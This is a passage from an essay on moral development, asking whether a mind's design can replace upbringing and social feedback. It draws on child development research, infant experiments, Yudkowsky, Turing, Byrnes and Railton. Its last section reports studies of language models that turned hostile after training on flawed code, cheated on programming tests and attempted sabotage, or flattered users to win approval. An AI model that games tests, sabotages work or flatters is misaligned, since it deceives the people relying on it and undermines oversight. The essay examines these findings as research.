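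The findings have limits. Mother and child may have influenced each other, since a toddler who smiles and shares is easier to praise. Two-year-olds who seem not to care when they hurt someone may also grow out of it. It is not clear that praise matters more than affection. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* treats the two separately and cites earlier research in which warmth and sensitivity each predicted lower callousness.

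Identical twins have the same genes, so genes can't explain the differences between them. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* found that when parents treated identical teenage twins differently, the twins also tended to differ in callousness. The link between parental warmth and callousness was weaker than it had been when the same twins were younger. However, parents may have treated one twin more harshly because that twin was already behaving worse.

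### Infants and helpers

If babies preferred kind behavior before anyone had taught them to, that would suggest part of morality is built in. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published an experiment that seemed to show such a preference. Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try to climb a steep hill. A second character pushed it up from below, and a third pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

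*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers the simpler explanation that infants may just like whatever they associate with bouncing. In the original films, the climber bounced when it reached the top with the helper's aid. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with new experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and social cues. She argued that infants preferred the helper when the climber's eyes pointed towards its goal, which would show them what it was trying to do.

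Later attempts to repeat the basic finding often failed. In a similar experiment in 2011, 75% of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another puppet open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues tried twice to reproduce this result and failed (*Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, 2015). Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper (*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, 2020). If three quarters of infants preferred helpers, a result that low would occur about once in 500 such experiments.

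The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. In 2025, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported its results for 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories. In the hill experiment, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The preference in this experiment is therefore either much weaker than the first study suggested or absent at that age.

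A preference for helpers may still appear under other conditions. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that eleven-month-olds looked longer at a character who had helped someone with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball story may be easier to follow than the hill story. But looking is weaker evidence of approval than reaching, because people also look longer at things that puzzle them.

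Even the original result would not have shown that infants are born good, because a six-month-old has already had six months of people responding to her. Preferring helpful people is also different from being helpful, since selfish people like to have helpful people around too.

### Another route to moral agency

Most of these studies treat concern for others as growing out of empathy, in the sense of feeling what others feel. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett questions whether moral agency requires empathy. In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), she compares autistic people with psychopaths. Both have been described as lacking empathy, but many autistic people are conscientious, unlike psychopaths.

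1. If moral agency required ordinary empathy, people with serious difficulties in empathy could not be moral agents.
2. Some autistic people have such difficulties and are moral agents.
3. So moral agency does not require ordinary empathy.

She thinks it instead requires being moved by the thought that something is a reason to act. A man might be unable to tell from his sister's face that she is upset, but when she tells him that his jokes about her cooking hurt her, he stops making them because he sees that her being hurt is a reason to stop. He cares about reasons but has trouble noticing some of them. A psychopath may notice at once that she is hurt and keep joking.

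The second premise depends on whether "empathy" means working out what someone feels or being moved by it. Autistic people seem to have more difficulty with the first. The man in the example may feel awful once he learns he has hurt his sister. If so, he has the part of empathy that matters most for caring about her, and Kennett's conclusion that reason alone is enough for morality doesn't follow. McGeer has also argued that autistic people's moral concern may come from a strong feeling for order and rules, which would be another emotional source of morality rather than pure respect for reasons.

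On any of these accounts, minds of different designs can become conscientious in different ways. A boy who can't read his classmates' faces may miss feedback that works for most children, but he may still learn from a teacher who explains why they are angry with him. However, the autistic adults Kennett discusses did not grow up alone, so their example doesn't show how conscientious they could have become if nobody had ever explained anything to them.

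Some of the Romanian adoptees had social difficulties that researchers called "quasi-autism" because they resembled autism but followed severe deprivation. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* identifies 26 adoptees who had it in childhood. Ordinary autism isn't caused by neglect, so a child's difficulty reading faces may come either from how her mind is built or from severe neglect in her first two years.

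## Whether better design can replace social feedback during development

The deprivation studies show what happens when human children go without ordinary care, but not what would happen to a mind with a different design. Suppose an engineer could rebuild the island baby's brain before the machine began to feed her. Could he make sure that she grew up kind, even though nobody would ever praise, scold or comfort her?

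In 2008 Yudkowsky published an argument that seems to support him. It was directed at people who hoped that raising an artificial mind in a loving family would make it kind, but the reasoning applies to any designed mind.

### The detached lever

Yudkowsky called their mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a story he had heard about an old science-fiction show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can fly through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever from its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then fly through asteroids too. In reality the lever would do nothing there, because it worked only by operating other machinery in the alien ship.

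Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about upbringing because they can see how children are treated but not why the treatment works. Parents can see themselves praising and scolding, and they can see that children who are treated differently behave differently. They can't see what in a child's brain gives praise and scolding these effects. Since nearly every child has it, it rarely shows up as a difference between children.

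What a learner gains from teaching depends on its design, since a lizard given a human education would not learn what a human does. When the adults around them speak a makeshift mixture of languages, children turn it into a language with a full grammar, so their brains must supply something that the adults did not. Yudkowsky adds that the Soviet Union tried and failed to raise selfless citizens, which he takes to show that no known childhood makes human beings selfless. This is weaker evidence, because Soviet children also grew up among adults who acted in their own interest.

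His other main idea comes from biology. Some animals grow a thick coat only when the weather turns cold. Such an animal needs instructions for making the coat, a way to sense cold, and a connection between them, so the cold alone doesn't produce the coat. An animal that always grows a thick coat needs only the instructions. The same argument can be made about kindness.

1. A loving upbringing makes a child kind only because the child has built-in responses that turn such treatment into kindness.
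2. A mind that becomes kind in response to loving treatment needs more machinery than a mind that is kind however anyone treats it.
3. So anyone who could build a mind that loving parents would make kind could more easily build a mind that is kind without them.

The first premise is hard to deny. If a mind wants only to make paperclips and nothing in it responds to affection, a happy childhood will not change that. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared raising such a mind in a family to trying to make a forklift stronger by having it lift weights.

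The economist Robin Hanson accepted that treating an artificial mind like a human child wouldn't be enough, but he also asked Yudkowsky to agree that its adult state would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that somebody had designed it to depend on its environment. He preferred to say that the adult would depend on how its programmers had made the child depend on its surroundings. This correction is fair, but Yudkowsky still concedes Hanson's point, because two copies of the same well-designed child could turn out differently in different homes.

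### When learning is simpler than knowing

The second premise is true of fur, because the more complicated animal has everything the simpler one has. It would also be true of kindness if kindness were a single fixed trait that was the same everywhere.

Another reader pointed out that general abilities don't follow this pattern. A creature that could multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902, but not 6 by 13, would need more machinery than one that could multiply any two numbers. Someone replied that this is true of algorithms in general, not just intelligence. If so, the exception is wider and covers anything a mind can do by following a general rule instead of storing separate answers.

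Suppose, for example, that a town has ten local customs, each of which could go either of two ways. People take off their shoes at the door or keep them on, accept a gift at once or refuse it first, and visit a widow in her first week of mourning or leave her alone. A designer who doesn't know where a mind will live might settle each custom by tossing a coin. The mind would then match five of its town's customs on average, and would have a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching all ten.

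A mind that learns by watching and copying needs ten observations, one of each custom. If the customs come up at random, it will need about 29 on average, because some will repeat before it has seen them all. Even if people break each custom one time in ten, a learner that copies the first example it sees will learn nine of the ten correctly on average.

The designer could study the town first and build in all ten customs, but he would then be observing the neighbors in the mind's place, and his information would go out of date. If one custom, chosen at random, switches every year, a mind with fixed settings can expect to match 5 + 5 × 0.8ᵗ of them after *t* years. It starts with ten matches and falls to about 6.6 after five years and 5.5 after ten, hardly better than the five expected from flipping a coin for each custom.

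Yudkowsky could answer that these are only manners and that kindness is the same in every town. The wish to comfort a widow may well be the same everywhere, but someone who acts on it by visiting her will intrude on her grief if the local custom is to leave widows alone. Building in the wish is therefore not enough to build a mind that comforts widows.

Learning also takes machinery, and for ten customs it may take more than ten fixed settings would. But that machinery needn't grow with the number of customs. If a rule for learning customs took as much code as, say, a thousand fixed settings, the learner would be the simpler design in any town with more than a thousand customs.

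Yudkowsky's own rough figures imply that humans are among the minds that have to learn. He guesses that about 7.5 megabytes of the genome, or about 60 million bits, determine how the brain wires itself. An adult brain has some 100 trillion connections, which would hold over a million times as much information even at one bit each. The rest has to come from experience or chance. He accepts that a mind must get some information from outside, but denies that getting it is the difficult part, since the mind must already be able to put it to the right use.

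A mind that needs less machinery is not necessarily easier to build. An engineer who has never heard a certain speech can build a device to record it and play it back, but he can't build one that plays the speech from the start, even though it wouldn't need a microphone. Similarly, if people can recognize kindness but can't describe it completely, a designer may be able to build a mind that learns kindness from examples without being able to write kindness into its design.

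A mind that only records what it observes will store a swindler's sales talk as well as a good man's advice. To learn kindness among people who aren't all kind, a mind must pick up some of what it observes and leave the rest, and something in its design has to make that selection. The detached-lever argument therefore supports the claim that an environment can't replace design much more strongly than the claim that design can replace an environment.

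### What punishment can teach

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, instead of trying to write the program of an adult mind. He thought this would save work, since he estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write the adult program, even if they discarded none of their work. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank pages.

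Turing's plan for a child machine didn't require a blank slate, which Yudkowsky says does not exist. Turing was even willing to consider building in a complete system of logic. He expected the first child machine to be a poor pupil. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, a process Turing compared to a faster kind of evolution. Teaching was therefore partly a way to find out which designs could benefit from it.

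Turing also noticed that a pupil can learn little from reward and punishment alone, because each one conveys at most a single yes or no. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and was hit for every wrong guess, and he expected the child to end up very sore. A teacher therefore needs a less painful way to convey more information, such as language. Turing cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that the kind of channel matters little as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

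Punishment may also leave the lesson unclear. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Scott Alexander considered a boy whose parents punish him for stealing cookies. The boy could learn "don't steal" or "don't let anyone catch you stealing". As long as his parents catch him every time, the two rules forbid the same thefts, so further punishment gives him no reason to learn one rather than the other.

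Alexander suggested that ordinary learning might lead to honesty. A five-year-old is bad at hiding things. He may try stealing only when he thinks he won't be caught, find that his parents catch him anyway, settle on never stealing, and keep the habit when he is old enough to get away with it. But Yudkowsky thinks that children build their morality from parts that evolution supplied, and that a mind without those parts would learn a different lesson from the same punishments.

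If Alexander is right, the order in which a mind develops matters, because a boy becomes honest only if he can be punished before he is cunning enough to avoid it. A mind that was as clever as an adult on its first day would skip that stage, so its teachers would need another way to teach it not to steal, rather than just not to get caught.

Parents might try explaining to a boy why he shouldn't have taken his sister's food. "Your sister was saving that for her lunch" gives him a reason that applies equally when no one is watching, and he learns far more from it than from a slap. But it will influence him only if he minds his sister going hungry, and the explanation doesn't create that concern from nothing.

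### A chess program in a loving home

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri makes a stronger claim for the importance of upbringing than Turing did. He imagines training an artificial mind in a way that resembles a human childhood in all the relevant respects, and he expects this training to matter more than the hardware and the learning method, at least if the mind is capable enough.

Viteri's main reason is that few kinds of mind work well. Accurate image-recognition networks, for example, tend to develop the same internal detectors for curves. Since values are made out of concepts, he thinks competent minds will also tend towards similar values. In his view, even octopuses would have reasonably human values by the time they invented today's artificial intelligence, because they would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade. Those would have required them to cooperate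 in larger and larger groups, which looks to him a lot like moral progress.

Viteri admits that he hasn't shown that large-scale cooperation leads to human values, since a civilization devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well. He also expects artificial minds to become dangerous long before any pressure to cooperate makes them good. His argument also supports the importance of upbringing less than he suggests, because if all sufficiently competent minds end up with similar values, neither upbringing nor design makes much difference to those values.

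Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Viteri couldn't specify a humanlike childhood without assuming a great deal about the child. A rock placed with a loving family would do nothing. When Viteri objected that he meant an artificial mind, Byrnes gave the example of a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years. The program has the same home as a human child but learns only chess. Children play with each other mostly because they want to, and Byrnes thinks this desire comes from their brains rather than their home.

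Byrnes also doubted that the learning method Viteri had in mind could produce a childhood. A program that learns only to predict what it will observe next can learn when *other people* say "I'm hungry", but it has no reason to say it when it needs something itself. If its makers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal as useless for prediction. Byrnes also mentioned the deaf children in Nicaragua who developed a grammar nobody had shown them. Viteri thought programs might also invent a language if they first practiced on other difficult problems and then had to communicate with one another.

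Byrnes then described an exact artificial copy of a sociopath's brain, in a humanlike body, with loving parents and an ordinary school. He expected it to grow up to be a sociopath, and Viteri agreed. Viteri then narrowed his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above *some* level of competence, though he hadn't identified that level or made "matters more" precise.

The new claim is hard to test because Viteri hasn't said where the level is. Byrnes pointed out that cruel people can be brilliant scientists or very skilled politicians. Viteri can reply that these people fall below the level, but without specifying it he could say this about anyone.

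Whether design or social environment matters more also depends on which minds are compared. Much of the variation in behavior among children with ordinary human brains could come from their homes. Nearly all of the difference in behavior between a child and a chess program comes from design, even if both are in the same home.

### What to build in

Byrnes proposes that designers find out which inborn drives lie behind human compassion and moral feeling, build them into an artificial mind, and then give it suitable experience. Designers might also improve on human nature by strengthening the drive behind compassion and weakening the one that makes people enjoy others' misfortunes. Byrnes thinks those two drives can be separated, but he expects side effects and says that other good and bad drives may be inseparable.

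Byrnes doesn't think that parents' teaching is the most important part of a child's social experience. On his reading of behavioral genetics, differences between ordinary homes have little effect on the adults children become, because grown children move away and settle into habits that suit their temperaments. The studies of deprivation in Romanian institutions don't contradict this, because those institutions were nothing like ordinary homes. Byrnes also accepts that people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life.

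In his view, children learn more from watching people than from instruction and correction, which he says are less common in most societies than Western parents assume. If so, films could teach much of what a family teaches. Using films would save a lot of time for an artificial mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one, since it could live through twenty years in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take thirty weeks, unless several copies could talk to different people and pool what they learned.

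Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that less needs to be built in, and that curiosity, a default trust in others and a good general ability to learn could be enough for a child to acquire ethical competence from experience. The trust has to come first, because an infant who refused to rely on anyone before seeing proof of their reliability would miss the experiences that could provide it. So she starts by trusting people and becomes more selective when some of them let her down.

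Railton points out that toddlers will try to help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward, and that three- and four-year-olds resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. He concludes that children work out a good deal of ethics for themselves instead of just absorbing what adults tell them. But toddlers would also behave this way if helpfulness were one of the inborn drives Byrnes describes. People have also been helping them for a year or more, so their behavior doesn't show the minimum a designer would have to build in.

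Railton objects to replacing learning from social feedback with built-in ethical principles, because people still disagree about which principles are right, and because applying a principle takes understanding that the principle doesn't contain. A rule about keeping promises, for example, doesn't specify when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds.

His classroom polls show how hard it can be to find a rule behind people's judgments. In two stories, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the first, you can save them by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% of students said you shouldn't beckon. In the second, you can save the workers by waving them off the track, but another man will see you wave, step onto the track and be killed. Between 70% and 90% said you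 should wave.

A rule against using someone's death as a means would explain both answers, but it also forbids something about 80% of Railton's students approved of, which was switching the trolley onto a loop of track where it will stop only because it hits a man. Railton suspects they were judging what kind of person would do each thing. Most would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving or for switching the trolley.

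The polls were not controlled experiments, and Railton calls them only suggestive. People's inability to state a rule also doesn't show that they learned it from one another. People in many cultures give similar answers to the standard trolley cases, either because the response is inborn or, as Railton thinks, because it comes from experiences nearly everyone has. In either case, a designer can't write in a rule that nobody can state, so he will have to copy people's judgments or let the mind learn them.

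Railton hopes that this kind of learning would be hard to remove from a highly intelligent mind, because the same abilities help people gain knowledge together. He cites research linking psychopathy to poor attention and poor impulse control. He grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that exploiting a trusting community is easier than building one. This gives a community good reason to want trustworthy members, but it doesn't give a manipulator who already lives there a reason to become trustworthy.

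### Four things that other minds provide

None of these writers thinks that design or experience alone is enough. They disagree about how much of the experience a designer could supply by other means, and the answer differs for different things that a social environment provides.

| What other minds provide | Could design replace it? | Could records replace it? | Could simulated company replace it? |
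|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions, such as concern for others | In principle | Perhaps, in a mind that can learn them from examples | Perhaps |
| Information about particular others | Only if the designer has it | Partly, until it goes out of date | Only as far as its maker has it |
| Correction of errors | Partly | Partly | Partly, if it makes different errors |
| The others themselves | No | No | Only if the companions have minds |

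Design has the best chance of replacing social feedback in the case of dispositions, since they depend on other people only causally, as the island twin shows. An engineer could try to produce the island baby's concern directly or find a substitute for whatever normally produces it. If all a baby needs is for something to come when she cries, a machine that always came might be enough. Nobody has tested this on a child, and Harlow's experiments don't settle it for monkeys either, because his cloth mothers didn't respond.

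The island twin can care about others without knowing that the sailor can't swim. A designer could have built that knowledge into her only if he knew the sailor or had heard about him. A letter from the sailor's wife would help, but the sailor may have taken swimming lessons since she wrote it. A simulation of the sailor would reflect only what its programmer knew about him. The hunter in the stag hunt had the same problem, because she didn't know which village she was in.

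The twin can correct some mistakes alone, such as eating the wrong berries. But if she makes a joke that humiliates the sailor, she may find out only from his face or what he says. She can learn from records which jokes have hurt people before, and a good designer can make her careful, but she can't learn from either how the sailor took her joke.

The designer might give a developing mind an inner critic, or simulated companions who object when it does wrong. How useful they are depends on whether they overlook the same wrongs as the mind does. Suppose the mind fails to notice one in ten of the wrongs it does, and its critic also misses one in ten. Only one wrong in a hundred will escape them both if their oversights are independent, but one in ten will if the critic has exactly the same blind spots. Real people have different pasts and notice when something hurts them, so they are likely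 to catch more, which is one reason to think of their responses as scaffolding for moral agency. But they can also share a blind spot, as people did in towns that saw nothing wrong with shutting disabled people away.

A mind that could never revise its values would keep its designer's mistakes permanently. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, observes that parents have always faced this problem. They pass on their values, but they also give children a protected place to explore and invent new ones, because each generation grows up in a slightly different world. Children can even reject what their parents taught them, which lets them correct their parents' mistakes but also discard good values. A designer therefore has to decide which values they are confident enough to make permanent.

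Better design can't replace other people themselves, because a relationship partly consists of the other person. The engineer can't give the island baby a friend, no matter how he rebuilds her brain. She could grow up perfectly disposed to keep promises and never have anyone to make one to. Films and diaries would teach her about people, but she would still be alone.

If a developing mind's only companions are simulations without minds, it is still alone and wrongly believes it has company. Companions with minds would give it a real social environment, so design would not have replaced social feedback. The engineer would also have created several beings that matter for their own sakes, and couldn't justify switching them off just because the first mind's education was finished.

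### What trained language models add

Some artificial systems already learn some of their behavior from feedback. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, mostly from human writing. Its makers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. People dispute whether such a system has a mind, but its behavior is easy to observe, and experimenters can retrain it in ways that nobody could try on a child.

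Language models learn from text that records people arguing, apologizing, gossiping and giving advice, so they don't test what design could achieve without society. A well-behaved model is some evidence that records of social interaction can substitute for taking part in it, but no evidence that an engineer could build such a model without either.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained no opinions about people or ethics. Afterwards, about a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, and some said machines should enslave humans. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the person in each example requested it for a security class.

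Like one of Yudkowsky's levers, the extra training was a small change with large effects elsewhere, but no engineer had designed the mechanism that produced them. The model had probably learned from human writing that someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is likely to be malicious in other ways, while a teacher who prepares flawed code for a class is not. Yudkowsky was right that training depends on what is already in the mind, but some of that can come from earlier learning.

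Later studies support this reading. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, found that such training strengthened an internal pattern associated with villainous characters. Training the model on a few hundred good answers restored its earlier behavior. That year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and found that it also began to misbehave in other tasks, even attempting sabotage. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

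In both the security class and the permitted cheating, the act stayed the same but its social meaning changed. Similarly, a child who takes a cookie from a plate marked "help yourself" doesn't learn to steal. The comparison with children is limited, though, because a few hundred good examples would be unlikely to reform a callous teenager as they can a model.

Developers have also tried replacing some of the people who give feedback with a model. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices help train the model that produces the answers. Anthropic's principles of January 2026 are much longer than its earlier ones and devote a larger share of their text to reasons. Viteri dismisses this approach as another attempt to specify right and wrong by hand. That criticism is only partly fair, because the judging model relies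 on the meanings of words such as "harmful", which it learned from human writing.

Using one model to judge another can save human raters a lot of work, but it may miss errors they would have caught. If both models learned from much the same text, they may share blind spots, just as the island twin may share hers with an inner critic built to her own design.

Human feedback can go wrong as well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' approval of individual answers. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model can earn more approval by agreeing than by being right, much as the boy who learns "don't let anyone catch you stealing" can keep his parents' approval without becoming honest.

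In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, participants discussed a personal quarrel with a model. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Training a model on those ratings would teach it to flatter. The other person in the quarrel might have rated the answers very differently, but only the participants were asked for ratings.
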